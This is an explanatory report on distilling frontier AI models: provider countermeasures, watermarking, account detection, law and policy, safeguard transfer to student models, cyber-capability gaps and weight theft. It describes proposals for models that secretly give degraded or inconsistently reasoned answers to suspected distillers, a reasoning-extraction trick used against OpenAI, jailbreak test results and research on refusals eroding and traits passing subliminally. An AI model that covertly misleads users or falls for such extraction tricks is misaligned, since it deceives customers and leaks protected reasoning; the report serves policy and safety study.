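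A provider could change answers only for accounts it suspects of distillation, leaving most customers unaffected. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI made this one of three immediate recommendations to American AI companies, along with better detection and shared intelligence. The suggested methods, as reported in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, include limiting how deeply the model reasons for a suspect, varying its style, and having it reach correct conclusions through inconsistent reasoning. The provider can also send the suspect's requests to a weaker model without telling them. Once it has confirmed the distillation, it can alter the responses more freely.

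The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise to outputs to limit what anyone can learn from them. They concede that more noise makes a model less accurate and useful, and recommend combining a little noise with usage limits.

This plan depends on secrecy, because a distiller who notices the change will discard the data or switch accounts. According to the same advisory, the accused companies already run elaborate quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

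Secretly weakening a model's answers can anger customers, as Anthropic found in June 2026. It had built hidden safeguards into Fable 5 that made the model less helpful with requests about developing frontier language models. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about model releases, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, but the outcry was still large. A day later, Willison reported that Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible. Anthropic said it had hidden them because customers can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a visible one has to be broader and blocks more innocent requests.

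Those safeguards were not aimed at distillation. Anthropic had told customers from the start how it handled suspected distillation. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* records that when Fable's filters flagged a request as distillation, the older Opus 4.8 answered it and the customer received a notice. A wrongly flagged customer who is notified can complain or rephrase the request. Under the agencies' plan, that customer would get worse answers without knowing why. A researcher testing the model would publish the wrong score, which is presumably why the agencies want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of any changes.

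### Watermarks

A watermark leaves the answers useful and helps the provider prove afterwards that somebody trained on them. Allouah and colleagues mention a well-known design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, and a newer method called antidistillation fingerprinting. In the 2023 design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists, differently at each position, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

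A student that trains on enough of this text should pick up some of the same preference. To test a suspect model, the provider has it write a long passage and calculates

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $g$ the number of green ones, and $\gamma$ the share that would be green by chance. If half should be green and the suspect's model writes 5,200 green tokens in 10,000, then $z$ is 4, which would happen by luck about three times in 100,000. Even a preference of 51 per cent would be unmistakable in 100,000 tokens, where $z$ is 6.3. The provider can collect as much text as it likes if the suspect sells access or publishes its weights. (The formula treats the tokens as independent, so a careful test also has to discount repeated phrases.)

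A positive result would not prove that the developer broke any rules. The model could have picked up the mark from the public web, which is how DeepSeek says OpenAI's answers got into V3's training data. A provider could address this by using a separate key for suspicious accounts, since a match with that key could hardly have come from ordinary web pages. A distiller could weaken the mark by having another model rewrite the answers, and long reinforcement learning afterwards would probably weaken it further. A watermark would at least give outsiders evidence they could check, which the American accusations have so far lacked.

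### Finding the accounts

Most of the protection in daily use depends on detecting the distiller. Providers look at how an account behaves and what it shares with other accounts. The agencies list several warning signs, which are nonstop use, new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, and sudden changes in identifying details. Anthropic caught the DeepSeek accounts partly because they sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods.

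A provider can tell very little from a single request about whether a customer is distilling its model. Anthropic published a prompt similar to ones it had seen in bulk, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. Thousands of ordinary businesses might write the same thing. The provider never sees what customers do with the answers, so it can't be sure of their purpose. A company that stores a million answers may be training a rival model, testing a product, or building a search tool for its own staff. Constant use is also a weaker sign of distillation than it was, because honest customers now run software agents overnight.

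Distillers are rare, so even a good detector flags mostly honest customers. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 95 distillers and 999 honest customers, so only about 9 per cent of the flagged accounts belong to distillers. This is a strong argument against secretly spoiling the answers sent to suspected accounts, and for looking at groups of accounts, since a thousand unrelated customers seldom share a payment card.

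Groups are also easier to detect when companies combine what they see, because a campaign that spreads its requests over Anthropic, Google, a cloud provider and a reseller may look small to each of them. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. The agencies want companies to routinely exchange network addresses, query volumes and timing patterns. Competitors have good reason, though, to be careful about sharing information about their customers.

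Developers use identity checks to make it harder for distillers to get accounts. Anthropic has tightened its checks for the programmes it says distillers exploited most, those for students and teachers, security researchers, and start-ups. These customers are also the least likely to have a company registration or a long payment history. A check at sign-up does little to stop someone from opening an account in a real name and then renting it out, and when Anthropic bans one of a reseller's accounts, the reseller switches to another.

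Detection therefore works best against the largest campaigns. Anthropic found tens of millions of exchanges, but Kopiczko and colleagues' student models learned their AppWorld skills from 4,218 responses, collected in 270 runs of Luna on 90 tasks. One busy programmer could produce that many responses. A distiller who wants a single skill and chooses tasks carefully may never stand out, but collecting billions of tokens for broad ability is much harder to hide.

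### Contract and the courts

The simplest claim a provider could bring is breach of its terms of service, but those terms bind only those who agreed to them. A Chinese developer that bought its transcripts from a reseller may never have done so. Even if the provider won in an American court, it would struggle to collect damages from a company whose assets are in China.

*License to Distill*, by the venture-capital firm Variant, distinguishes between authorised and unauthorised users. An authorised user has a valid account and uses the product, but may then sell the transcripts. An unauthorised user is one whom the provider has banned or whose access it has revoked. Most of the other legal theories are much stronger against unauthorised users.

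Copyright is poorly suited to stopping distillation. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, so probably nobody owns the copyright in an answer that a model wrote by itself. The large developers' terms have also generally assigned any rights in an output to the customer. A developer that defends its own training on other people's books as fair use would also have to explain why a rival's training on its outputs is not fair use.

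Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An answer the provider sends to a paying customer is hardly secret, and the federal statute expressly permits reverse engineering. Encrypted reasoning has a better claim to protection. The statute also counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, which would help a provider act against people who use false accounts. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy much of an insurance database could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single entry. A provider could argue that millions of answers similarly reveal something about its model that no single answer does. That would stretch the precedent, because a model isn't a fixed list of facts like the database in that case.

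The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that someone entitled to use part of a system does not break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. The same reasoning probably protects a paying customer who trains a model on the answers. But a provider would have a reasonable case against someone who returns under a false name after a ban, if it could find a defendant within reach of the courts.

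### Congress and sanctions

Congress had passed no law against distillation by early December 2026. The main proposal is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. In a mid-November student opinion piece, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass the act and to sanction the Chinese companies involved.

A Republican and a Democrat introduced a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, on 22 October. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing such attacks. The bill went to the House science committee.

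Neither bill has much time, because bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Late measures are usually attached to the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three measures on China to it, all concerning chips or the machines that make them. If the bills lapse, their sponsors would have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but hostility to Chinese distillation is not confined to one party.

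The executive branch could act without Congress by putting the accused companies on the Entity List, which bars American firms from exporting to them without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that it had not listed them over distillation or issued a comprehensive distillation policy. A listing would probably do little to stop distillation directly, because the companies already rely on intermediaries, who would carry on. But it would threaten the companies' access to chips, software and cloud services from suppliers who obey the rules.

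Another approach is to make the copied model less profitable. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, two Republican committee chairmen in the House recommended in November that the government ban Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, partly because of distillation. Federal civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek's technology. But a federal purchasing rule wouldn't apply to companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, where the chairmen's investigation found Chinese models, or to customers outside the United States.

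Observers have doubted from the start that official measures would achieve much. Lawfare, a website on national security law, predicted in the spring that the White House's plan would not frighten Chinese developers. Uren (2026) published *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* a few days after Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba became public. The trade in resold accounts supports these doubts, because its ordinary customers would keep it going even without the distillers.

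### Rules that would catch ordinary research

Lambert objected in a May 2026 essay, *The Distillation Panic*, that broad rules against distillation would catch ordinary research. How much research a rule would catch depends on how it defines distillation. Hansen, for example, describes distillation as a process that uses false accounts, which makes wrongdoing part of the definition. A law that instead covered any training on another company's outputs would apply to Stanford's Alpaca, to s1, and to much academic work with small models.

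A broad rule would also apply to research on defences. Allouah and colleagues trained a student on outputs from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two November papers did the same with Luna. Without such experiments, providers would not know that students learn almost as much from reasoning summaries as from full traces, or that antidistillation sampling fails against a student that adapts. The rule might stop more research than distillation, because university lawyers would advise against anything doubtful, while a company in Hangzhou that already uses false accounts would take little notice.

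Supporters of new rules can fairly reply that a narrow definition would leave out an authorised user who sells his transcripts, and that intent is too hard to prove. But a rule against lying to a provider or returning after a ban would cover most of the conduct Anthropic has described, and a court could identify violations from account records without deciding what counts as a competing model. The standard the AI Cyber Defense Act asks for would be voluntary, so a mistake in it would do less harm than a mistake in a criminal statute.

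### Not selling access

Rivals cannot distill a model that only its developer can use. Developers already restrict access partly. Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it restricts access to its Mythos models worldwide.

Suppose a new model earns $500 million a month while it is ahead of its rivals, which would normally take seven months to catch up but can do so in four by distilling it. The company still earns $2 billion by selling access before they catch up, whereas withholding the model would preserve its full lead but bring in nothing from customers. Even if distillation halves a model's value, selling access is usually better than withholding it, and the company needs the money to train its next model.

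Withholding a model makes commercial sense only if the company gains more from using it internally, for example to speed up its own research, than from selling access, or if it can sell something nearly as good. It could sell a smaller model distilled from the withheld one, though rivals could then distil the smaller model. Delaying release by a few months, or releasing first to trusted customers, loses less income but protects the model for less time.

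Limiting sales by nationality is difficult, as Anthropic found in June when it had to switch off Fable 5 for everyone. Because of that shutdown, some customers who need a reliable supplier will look at open-weight models they can run themselves.

Withholding a model also does little good if other companies keep selling theirs, because a distiller who loses access to one American model can switch to another. A company that withholds its best model would lose sales, and its rivals' student models would still improve. The companies could avoid this only by withholding their models together, which competition law may not allow without government approval. The government has its own reasons to want a longer lead, since it values military and political advantages that bring developers no revenue, but it has not offered to compensate developers for lost sales.

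## Whether safeguards and dangerous skills pass to the student

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of illicit distillation and gave both commercial and safety reasons for stopping it. Anthropic said that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and were unlikely to keep those of the American models they were distilled from, but it reported no test of this. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) repeats the concern. The safety argument is sound only if distillation passes on the teacher's dangerous skills without its safeguards.

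### How a refusal reaches the student

Developers protect a hosted model by training it to refuse harmful requests and by running separate software that screens requests and answers. Distillation doesn't copy the screening software, because it isn't part of the answers. The student can learn to refuse, but only if its training data include refusals. A distiller who asks for programming help will get few refusals and will probably discard them, since they don't solve the programming problems.

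In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student learns a refusal that rarely appears in its training data. They trained two small teacher models to refuse any request containing certain trigger words and to answer normally otherwise. They then trained four students on the teachers' responses to ordinary instructions. The teachers refused at least 99 per cent of requests containing the trigger. The students refused 0.75 per cent of them before training and 1.1 per cent after training on the teachers' text. Students trained on the teachers' full probabilities instead refused 57.5 per cent.

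A customer of a closed model gets only the text, so this result supports Anthropic. The support is indirect, though, because the teachers had learned to give one stock sentence in response to arbitrary words, which is much simpler than judging whether a request is harmful. In the same experiments, knowledge passed through text more easily. When teachers had trained on questions from GPQA, the science test, their students gained almost five points on it from ordinary responses.

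A developer who wants refusals can also distil them on purpose. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, yet its student learned the safety behaviour and still answered harmless questions.

### How further training weakens refusals

Most distillers start from an open-weight model that already refuses some requests, and training it on harmless material can weaken those refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small models on a standard set of about 15,000 everyday instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with on the test where distillation did that model the most damage. The "chat format" includes the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

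| Student | Before | Distilled, plain format | Distilled, chat format | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

The teachers were larger, safety-trained models from the same families, but the students' safeguards still weakened. For Gemma and Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions, without a teacher, weakened safeguards just as much. The loss therefore seems to come mostly from further training of any sort, so a developer who never used a rival's outputs would also have to repair it.

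### Tests of open-weight models

Government testers have found weak safeguards in several Chinese models. The newest assessment, by the British and American government institutes that test AI models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), covers Moonshot's Kimi K3. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or from attacking a simulated network. The institutes switched off the screening software on the American models to measure the models' full ability, so these results don't compare the two countries' safeguards.

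CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) makes that comparison, with mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. It never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks that had no openly malicious framing. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

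NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

None of these tests isolates distillation as the cause, because none compares the same model trained with and without a rival's outputs. They compare finished models from companies that do different amounts of safety training. The GLM-5.2 comparison also tested American models with their screening software on, while GLM-5.2 had none, as someone running the downloaded weights would use it. Z.ai is one of the six companies that American agencies accuse of distillation, yet its model refused most of the openly malicious requests. Z.ai's own safety training may explain that, or GLM-5.2 may have learned some of its refusals from an American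 teacher model.

The safety of a capable open-weight model depends mainly on what it can do, and less on the quality of its refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, notes that anyone who holds the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. CAISI therefore treats its own results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

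### What the teacher's filters keep back

The teacher's safeguards might also protect the public indirectly, by keeping dangerous answers out of the student's training data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as an explanation for K3's uneven results. On ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models scored 76 per cent. The American models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 never did. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, those answers would have included little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block it.

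This is a journalist's inference, and GLM-5.2's results count against it. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of an American model released six months earlier, while its cyber ability matched that of one released only four months earlier. If the teacher's filters were holding back hacking skill in particular, the lag should have been longer for cyber ability. K3 may simply be weaker at long, difficult programming tasks, of which writing exploits is an extreme example.

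Filters also don't stop a student from learning general skills from harmless answers and applying them to a dangerous subject. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in hazardous chemistry. Training open models on a safeguarded frontier model's harmless answers closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. The gain was larger with stronger frontier models and more training data.

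This is the section's most worrying result for a provider, because each answer was harmless and contained nothing for the filter to block. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, so the company has good grounds for its concern about dangerous skills. But the students fell well short of the unrestricted model, and the result covers only one field. It might not apply to cyber attacks, where a model also has to work through many steps and recover from failures.

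### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits that no reader would find in its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The experimenters tell a teacher model to love owls, ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a student from the same base model on the remaining lists, without mentioning owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says owl.

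Cloud and colleagues found that the number lists passed on the teacher's preference for owls only when teacher and student shared a base model. In their explanation, giving the teacher this preference shifts its weights slightly, which affects the numbers it generates. Training a student with the same starting weights on those numbers moves its weights in a similar direction, so it develops the preference too. If the student starts with different weights, training on the same numbers moves them in a different direction.

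Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how strict this condition is, using small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal, then counted how many of the other students liked their teacher's favourite animal more than every control did. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming that animal, for those students only.

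| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that a shared base is not strictly necessary, but the effect is far weaker without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the difference to the model-specific part of the signal.

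Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on. It also mostly disappeared when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. Feng and colleagues reproduced the first finding using 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student with a very small add-on named cats 87 per cent of the time, while a fully trained student did so 3 per cent of the time. But they found that full training can transfer the trait given far more data, so the effect isn't limited to add-ons.

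Mansurov and colleagues report that a teacher model can pass even knowledge of a science test to a student through lists of numbers. They ran the necessary control, a teacher that had never seen the test, with only one student. That student scored 1.5 points higher on GPQA than it did with the control teacher, a difference of three questions out of 198 that could easily be chance. The gap was larger on an easier science test, at nearly nine points.

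A company distilling Claude or GPT has to start from another base model, so the hidden route should carry very little. A student trained on Claude's programming answers is unlikely to pick up Claude's caution from them unnoticed, and equally unlikely to pick up a hidden flaw. A developer that distils its own models, or builds on the same open-weight base as its teacher, has more reason to worry. (Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a shared base when students learned from the teacher's token probabilities, but closed services mostly withhold those.)

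Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that students trained on correct answers to reasoning and knowledge questions took on their teacher's attitude to risk. The student of a harm-avoiding teacher chose the safer option, while the student of a harm-accepting teacher accepted a risk of human harm. Distilling a cautious model may therefore pass on some of its caution, but a student that prefers the safer option in a dilemma will not necessarily refuse a dangerous request.

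### The lag on cyber tasks

Cyber attack is the dangerous skill with the best public measurements. AISI estimates that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

The estimate rests on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older and V4-Pro matched one five months older. AISI also ran the models on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore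 longer than the headline range. But the Chinese models were cheaper to run. A full-length run cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these figures. It also says they can't be used to predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The simulated network has no defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. Kimi K3, which the institutes tested later, averaged 17 steps and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the leading American models averaged 28.5.

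A student model that lags behind the frontier may still outperform its own teacher. The White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models do not match the originals' full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied by citing GLM 5.1, which Z.ai allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6. GLM 5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 on his ten private tests, in which a model must find and exploit real flaws, including one at a major American bank. The flaws were not public, so neither model could have memorised them.

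Lebovic says that his tests don't cover all of a model's abilities, and that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat GLM 5.1. The distillation is only alleged, so GLM 5.1 may have learned little from Opus. The Chinese models did less well in AISI's broader tests, where the later GLM-5.2 only equalled Opus 4.6 on short tasks and fell behind it on the network attack. Still, his general point is plausible. An exploit either works or fails, so a developer can use reinforcement learning to keep improving a student's exploit writing after the teacher's examples run out, and the teacher's filters don't affect that stage.

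## What stolen weights give that distillation does not

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model and doesn't have to wait for its release. A distiller can train a capable student on a rival's answers, but only once the rival starts selling them. Developers can also add reasoning to an open-weight model without a teacher, which breaks no rules but limits them to models that others have published.

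| | Thief of the weights | Distiller | Developer with an open model and no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the capability | Everything the model can do | Partial, best in the skills it asks about | Mostly what the base model can already do, in subjects a program can check |
| Delay | Probably days or weeks after the theft | Months after release | Depends on when someone publishes a good base model |
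| Money and compute | The break-in, then chips to run the model | The teacher's text, chips for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Little for basic reasoning, far more for a large run |
| Skill | Hacking or a recruited insider, and engineers to run the model | Choosing data and fitting it into a training pipeline | Reinforcement learning and a supply of good problems |
| Continued access | None for this model | Accounts throughout collection, and again for each new teacher | None after the download |
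| Chance of detection | Uncertain, and the thief keeps the file | High for a large campaign, low for a small one | None, because there is nothing illicit to find |
| Reach to models never released | Yes | No | No |

Stolen weights include abilities that no customer has noticed, while a distiller sees only the model's answers to the questions it thought to ask. A thief can also read the model's full reasoning and the probability it assigns to every token, and so can use it to train other models in ways that an API does not allow. Nobody can cut off the thief's access.

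A thief's delay is mostly the time it takes to get a very large model running. A distiller has to collect data and train on it, and an independent developer may wait a long time for a better base model.

Many organisations could afford to run a stolen model. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a three-terabyte model would need about 40 of them. At $2 per chip-hour, one installation would cost about $58,000 a month, though serving many users would take more chips. A distiller's largest early expense is the text generated by the model it is copying. Anthropic's Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. At that price, the four billion tokens in a run the size of DeepSeek's would cost $200,000, and 400 billion would cost $20 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a student model's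 capability depends partly on how many outputs the distiller can get and how much compute is available for training.

Stealing weights takes very different skills from distilling a model. In her Senate testimony, Toner lists several recent thefts from AI companies. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Linwei Ding, a Google employee, took a large amount of confidential material, much of it about the company's AI chips. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading American developers. None of these thieves is known to have taken a frontier model's weights, but the Mercor breach shows that someone can get that much data out of a company. Mercor may, however, have guarded its data less closely than a developer guards weights.

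Distillation takes research skill more than hacking skill. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman say that working another model's outputs into one's own training is a genuine research challenge. They want sanctions on companies that distill others' models, but concede that the amount of capability distillation transfers is "unclear and disputed".

A campaign against OpenAI in July 2026 shows that a distiller depends on continued access. The operators tried to extract the models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says they did not break its encryption or compromise a database. Punto Informatico's *Distillazione non autorizzata* reports that one method was to copy the encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and ask the model to write it out. Activity started low on 1 July and peaked on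 24 and 25 July, with more than 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. OpenAI had blocked it completely by 28 July. OpenAI linked the largest number of requests to people associated with Moonshot, but could not confirm that a single operator ran the campaign.

Distillers get caught often. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, although new accounts tend to replace the banned ones. Detection at least cuts off further answers, whereas a company that discovers a theft of weights cannot get the file back. The thief does have to break in again to get the next model, and by then the company may have fixed the weakness he used.

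Only theft can give an outsider the models that companies never sell. Toner says that frontier companies increasingly use their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their work. In Interconnects, Lambert says they also keep some models internal to generate training data for the ones they sell. A distiller may learn something from a public model trained on that data.

### How many months a thief saves

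Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it. A distiller then needs one month to collect data and three to train. The three months match Epoch AI's rough figure for a new training run, and the July campaign against OpenAI lasted about four weeks. If $I$ is the period of internal use, $C$ the time to collect data and $T$ the time to train, the distiller finishes

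$$I + C + T = 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 \text{ months}$$

after a thief could have taken the file. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In seven months it would rise by

$$14 \times \frac{7}{12} \approx 8 \text{ points}$$

which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months apart.

A thief who stole the weights once and did nothing with them would also be eight points behind by the time the distiller finishes. His advantage is having had a leading model for seven months, during which he could have used it, improved it or tried to steal its successor.

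Each extra month of internal use adds a month to the distiller's delay, during which the frontier moves about 1.2 points. With six months of internal use, the delay is ten months and the frontier moves about 12 points. With a year, the delay is 16 months and the frontier moves about 19 points. If training takes one month instead of three, the original delay falls from seven months to five, and the frontier moves about six points. Even a distiller who could collect data and train instantly would still finish three months after the thief, because the distiller can't buy the model's outputs before release.

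The assumed three months of internal use is close to what happened with Anthropic's Mythos models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. Fable 5, which has similar capabilities, was briefly available in June and returned to general sale on 1 July, 85 days after the Mythos announcement. Any internal use before April would make the period longer.

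The calculation assumes that the student ends up as good as its teacher. If it falls four points short, the distiller is 12 points behind the frontier after seven months, which is more than ten months of progress at Epoch AI's rate. But a distiller can start training while it is still collecting data, and it may already have learned much from the previous teacher.

The conversion from months to points is also rough. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months and eight points behind the frontier. At 14 points a year, four months would be less than five points. The mismatch comes partly from how Epoch AI measures the lag, since its stricter method gives six months, or about seven points.

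### The case that weight secrecy now decides less

A company can keep its weights secure and still sell much of the model's ability through its API. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that American companies have invested heavily in security programmes to protect weights, but distillers bypass these programmes. Once one Chinese developer has learned from an American model, others can distil from that developer's model without dealing with the American company. Chinese developers as a group may therefore need only one large distillation campaign to succeed, so the American company has to stop nearly every such campaign.

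Keeping weights secret matters less now that a follower doesn't have to pay for all of the training. Publishers of open-weight models have already paid for pre-training, which takes most of the computing. A follower can download one of these models, buy answers from a stronger model in the areas where the open one is weak, and use his own chips for reinforcement learning.

A distilled model is often good enough. A business that wants a cheap programming assistant may not care about the remaining gap between it and the frontier model. If the public can download a similar model four to six months later, stolen weights lose much of their value in that time.

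Interconnected argues that even withholding the best models would set back only some Chinese developers, and only temporarily. If so, followers can keep up without the leader's weights or outputs, and withholding either only delays them.

CNAS also argues that if distillation did not help, these capable companies would be making a remarkable strategic error in a very competitive market. It cites a researcher at Fudan University who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". This is reasonable evidence that distillation helps, but weak evidence about how much, since a frontier developer might spend $20 million on text to save two weeks.

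### The case that weight secrecy still decides much

Nobody has shown that a distiller can reproduce a frontier model across the full range of its abilities. CNAS reports that Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests such as SWE-Bench Verified than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. This pattern is consistent with programming skill being easier to distil, but CNAS acknowledges that it could also arise if Chinese companies had concentrated their limited resources on programming.

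The thief also gets the results of the leader's reinforcement learning, and can use the finished model at once or continue training it, while a distiller still has to do its own reinforcement learning. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could use them far more effectively on a stolen model than on a partial copy made by distillation.

OpenAI tested part of this difference by training copies of the same pre-trained student on material from a stronger model, as described in its November 2026 post *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Some copies learned only from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that customers can see. Others also had the stronger model's exact reasoning. According to Asianet Newsable, the students with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, and they kept their advantage at higher computing budgets after further reinforcement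 learning.

So stolen weights may be worth more even to someone who only wants a teacher, since they reveal all the reasoning. But the result conflicts with the experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues, in which a small student learned more from short summaries than from full traces. The teachers, students and tasks were different, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to emphasise the value of what it hides.

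The short lag of Chinese models may partly depend on distillation, so it does not prove that secrecy is useless. Wildeford and Bearman think distillation makes Chinese developers look more independent than they are. They compare the situation to the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. If they are right about distillation, the lag would grow when American companies stopped selling their best models. Nobody has tried this for long enough to find out whether the setback would be temporary, since customers lost access to Fable for less than three weeks and other strong American models remained on sale.

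Even a few months' lead may matter more when models speed up AI research. Epoch AI expects leading companies to be able to run more of the best models for this work than their rivals. In April it called the benefit noticeable but not game-changing, and it expects that benefit will probably grow. Under the earlier assumptions, a thief could use the model for his own research seven months before a distiller had anything comparable. He would still need many chips to run it at scale, so the theft would most help a rival that already has them.

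Interconnected suggests, half seriously, that letting a competitor distil might keep it behind, because a student cannot be more capable than its teacher, but concedes that resourceful people can surpass their teachers. Lambert likewise thinks it unlikely, though possible, that distilled Chinese models will pass the American frontier. A developer that relies on copying can start on each new skill only after the leader has sold it, but it can spend the time it saves on its own work.

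### When the outputs are not for sale

Weight secrecy matters most for abilities that the developer does not sell. iTnews reports that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable has filters that react to prompts on biology, chemistry and cyber security. When a filter is triggered, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, which Anthropic says happens in less than 5 per cent of sessions. A distiller can therefore buy nearly all of Fable's ordinary work, but Opus 4.8 will usually answer requests for help with an advanced attack.

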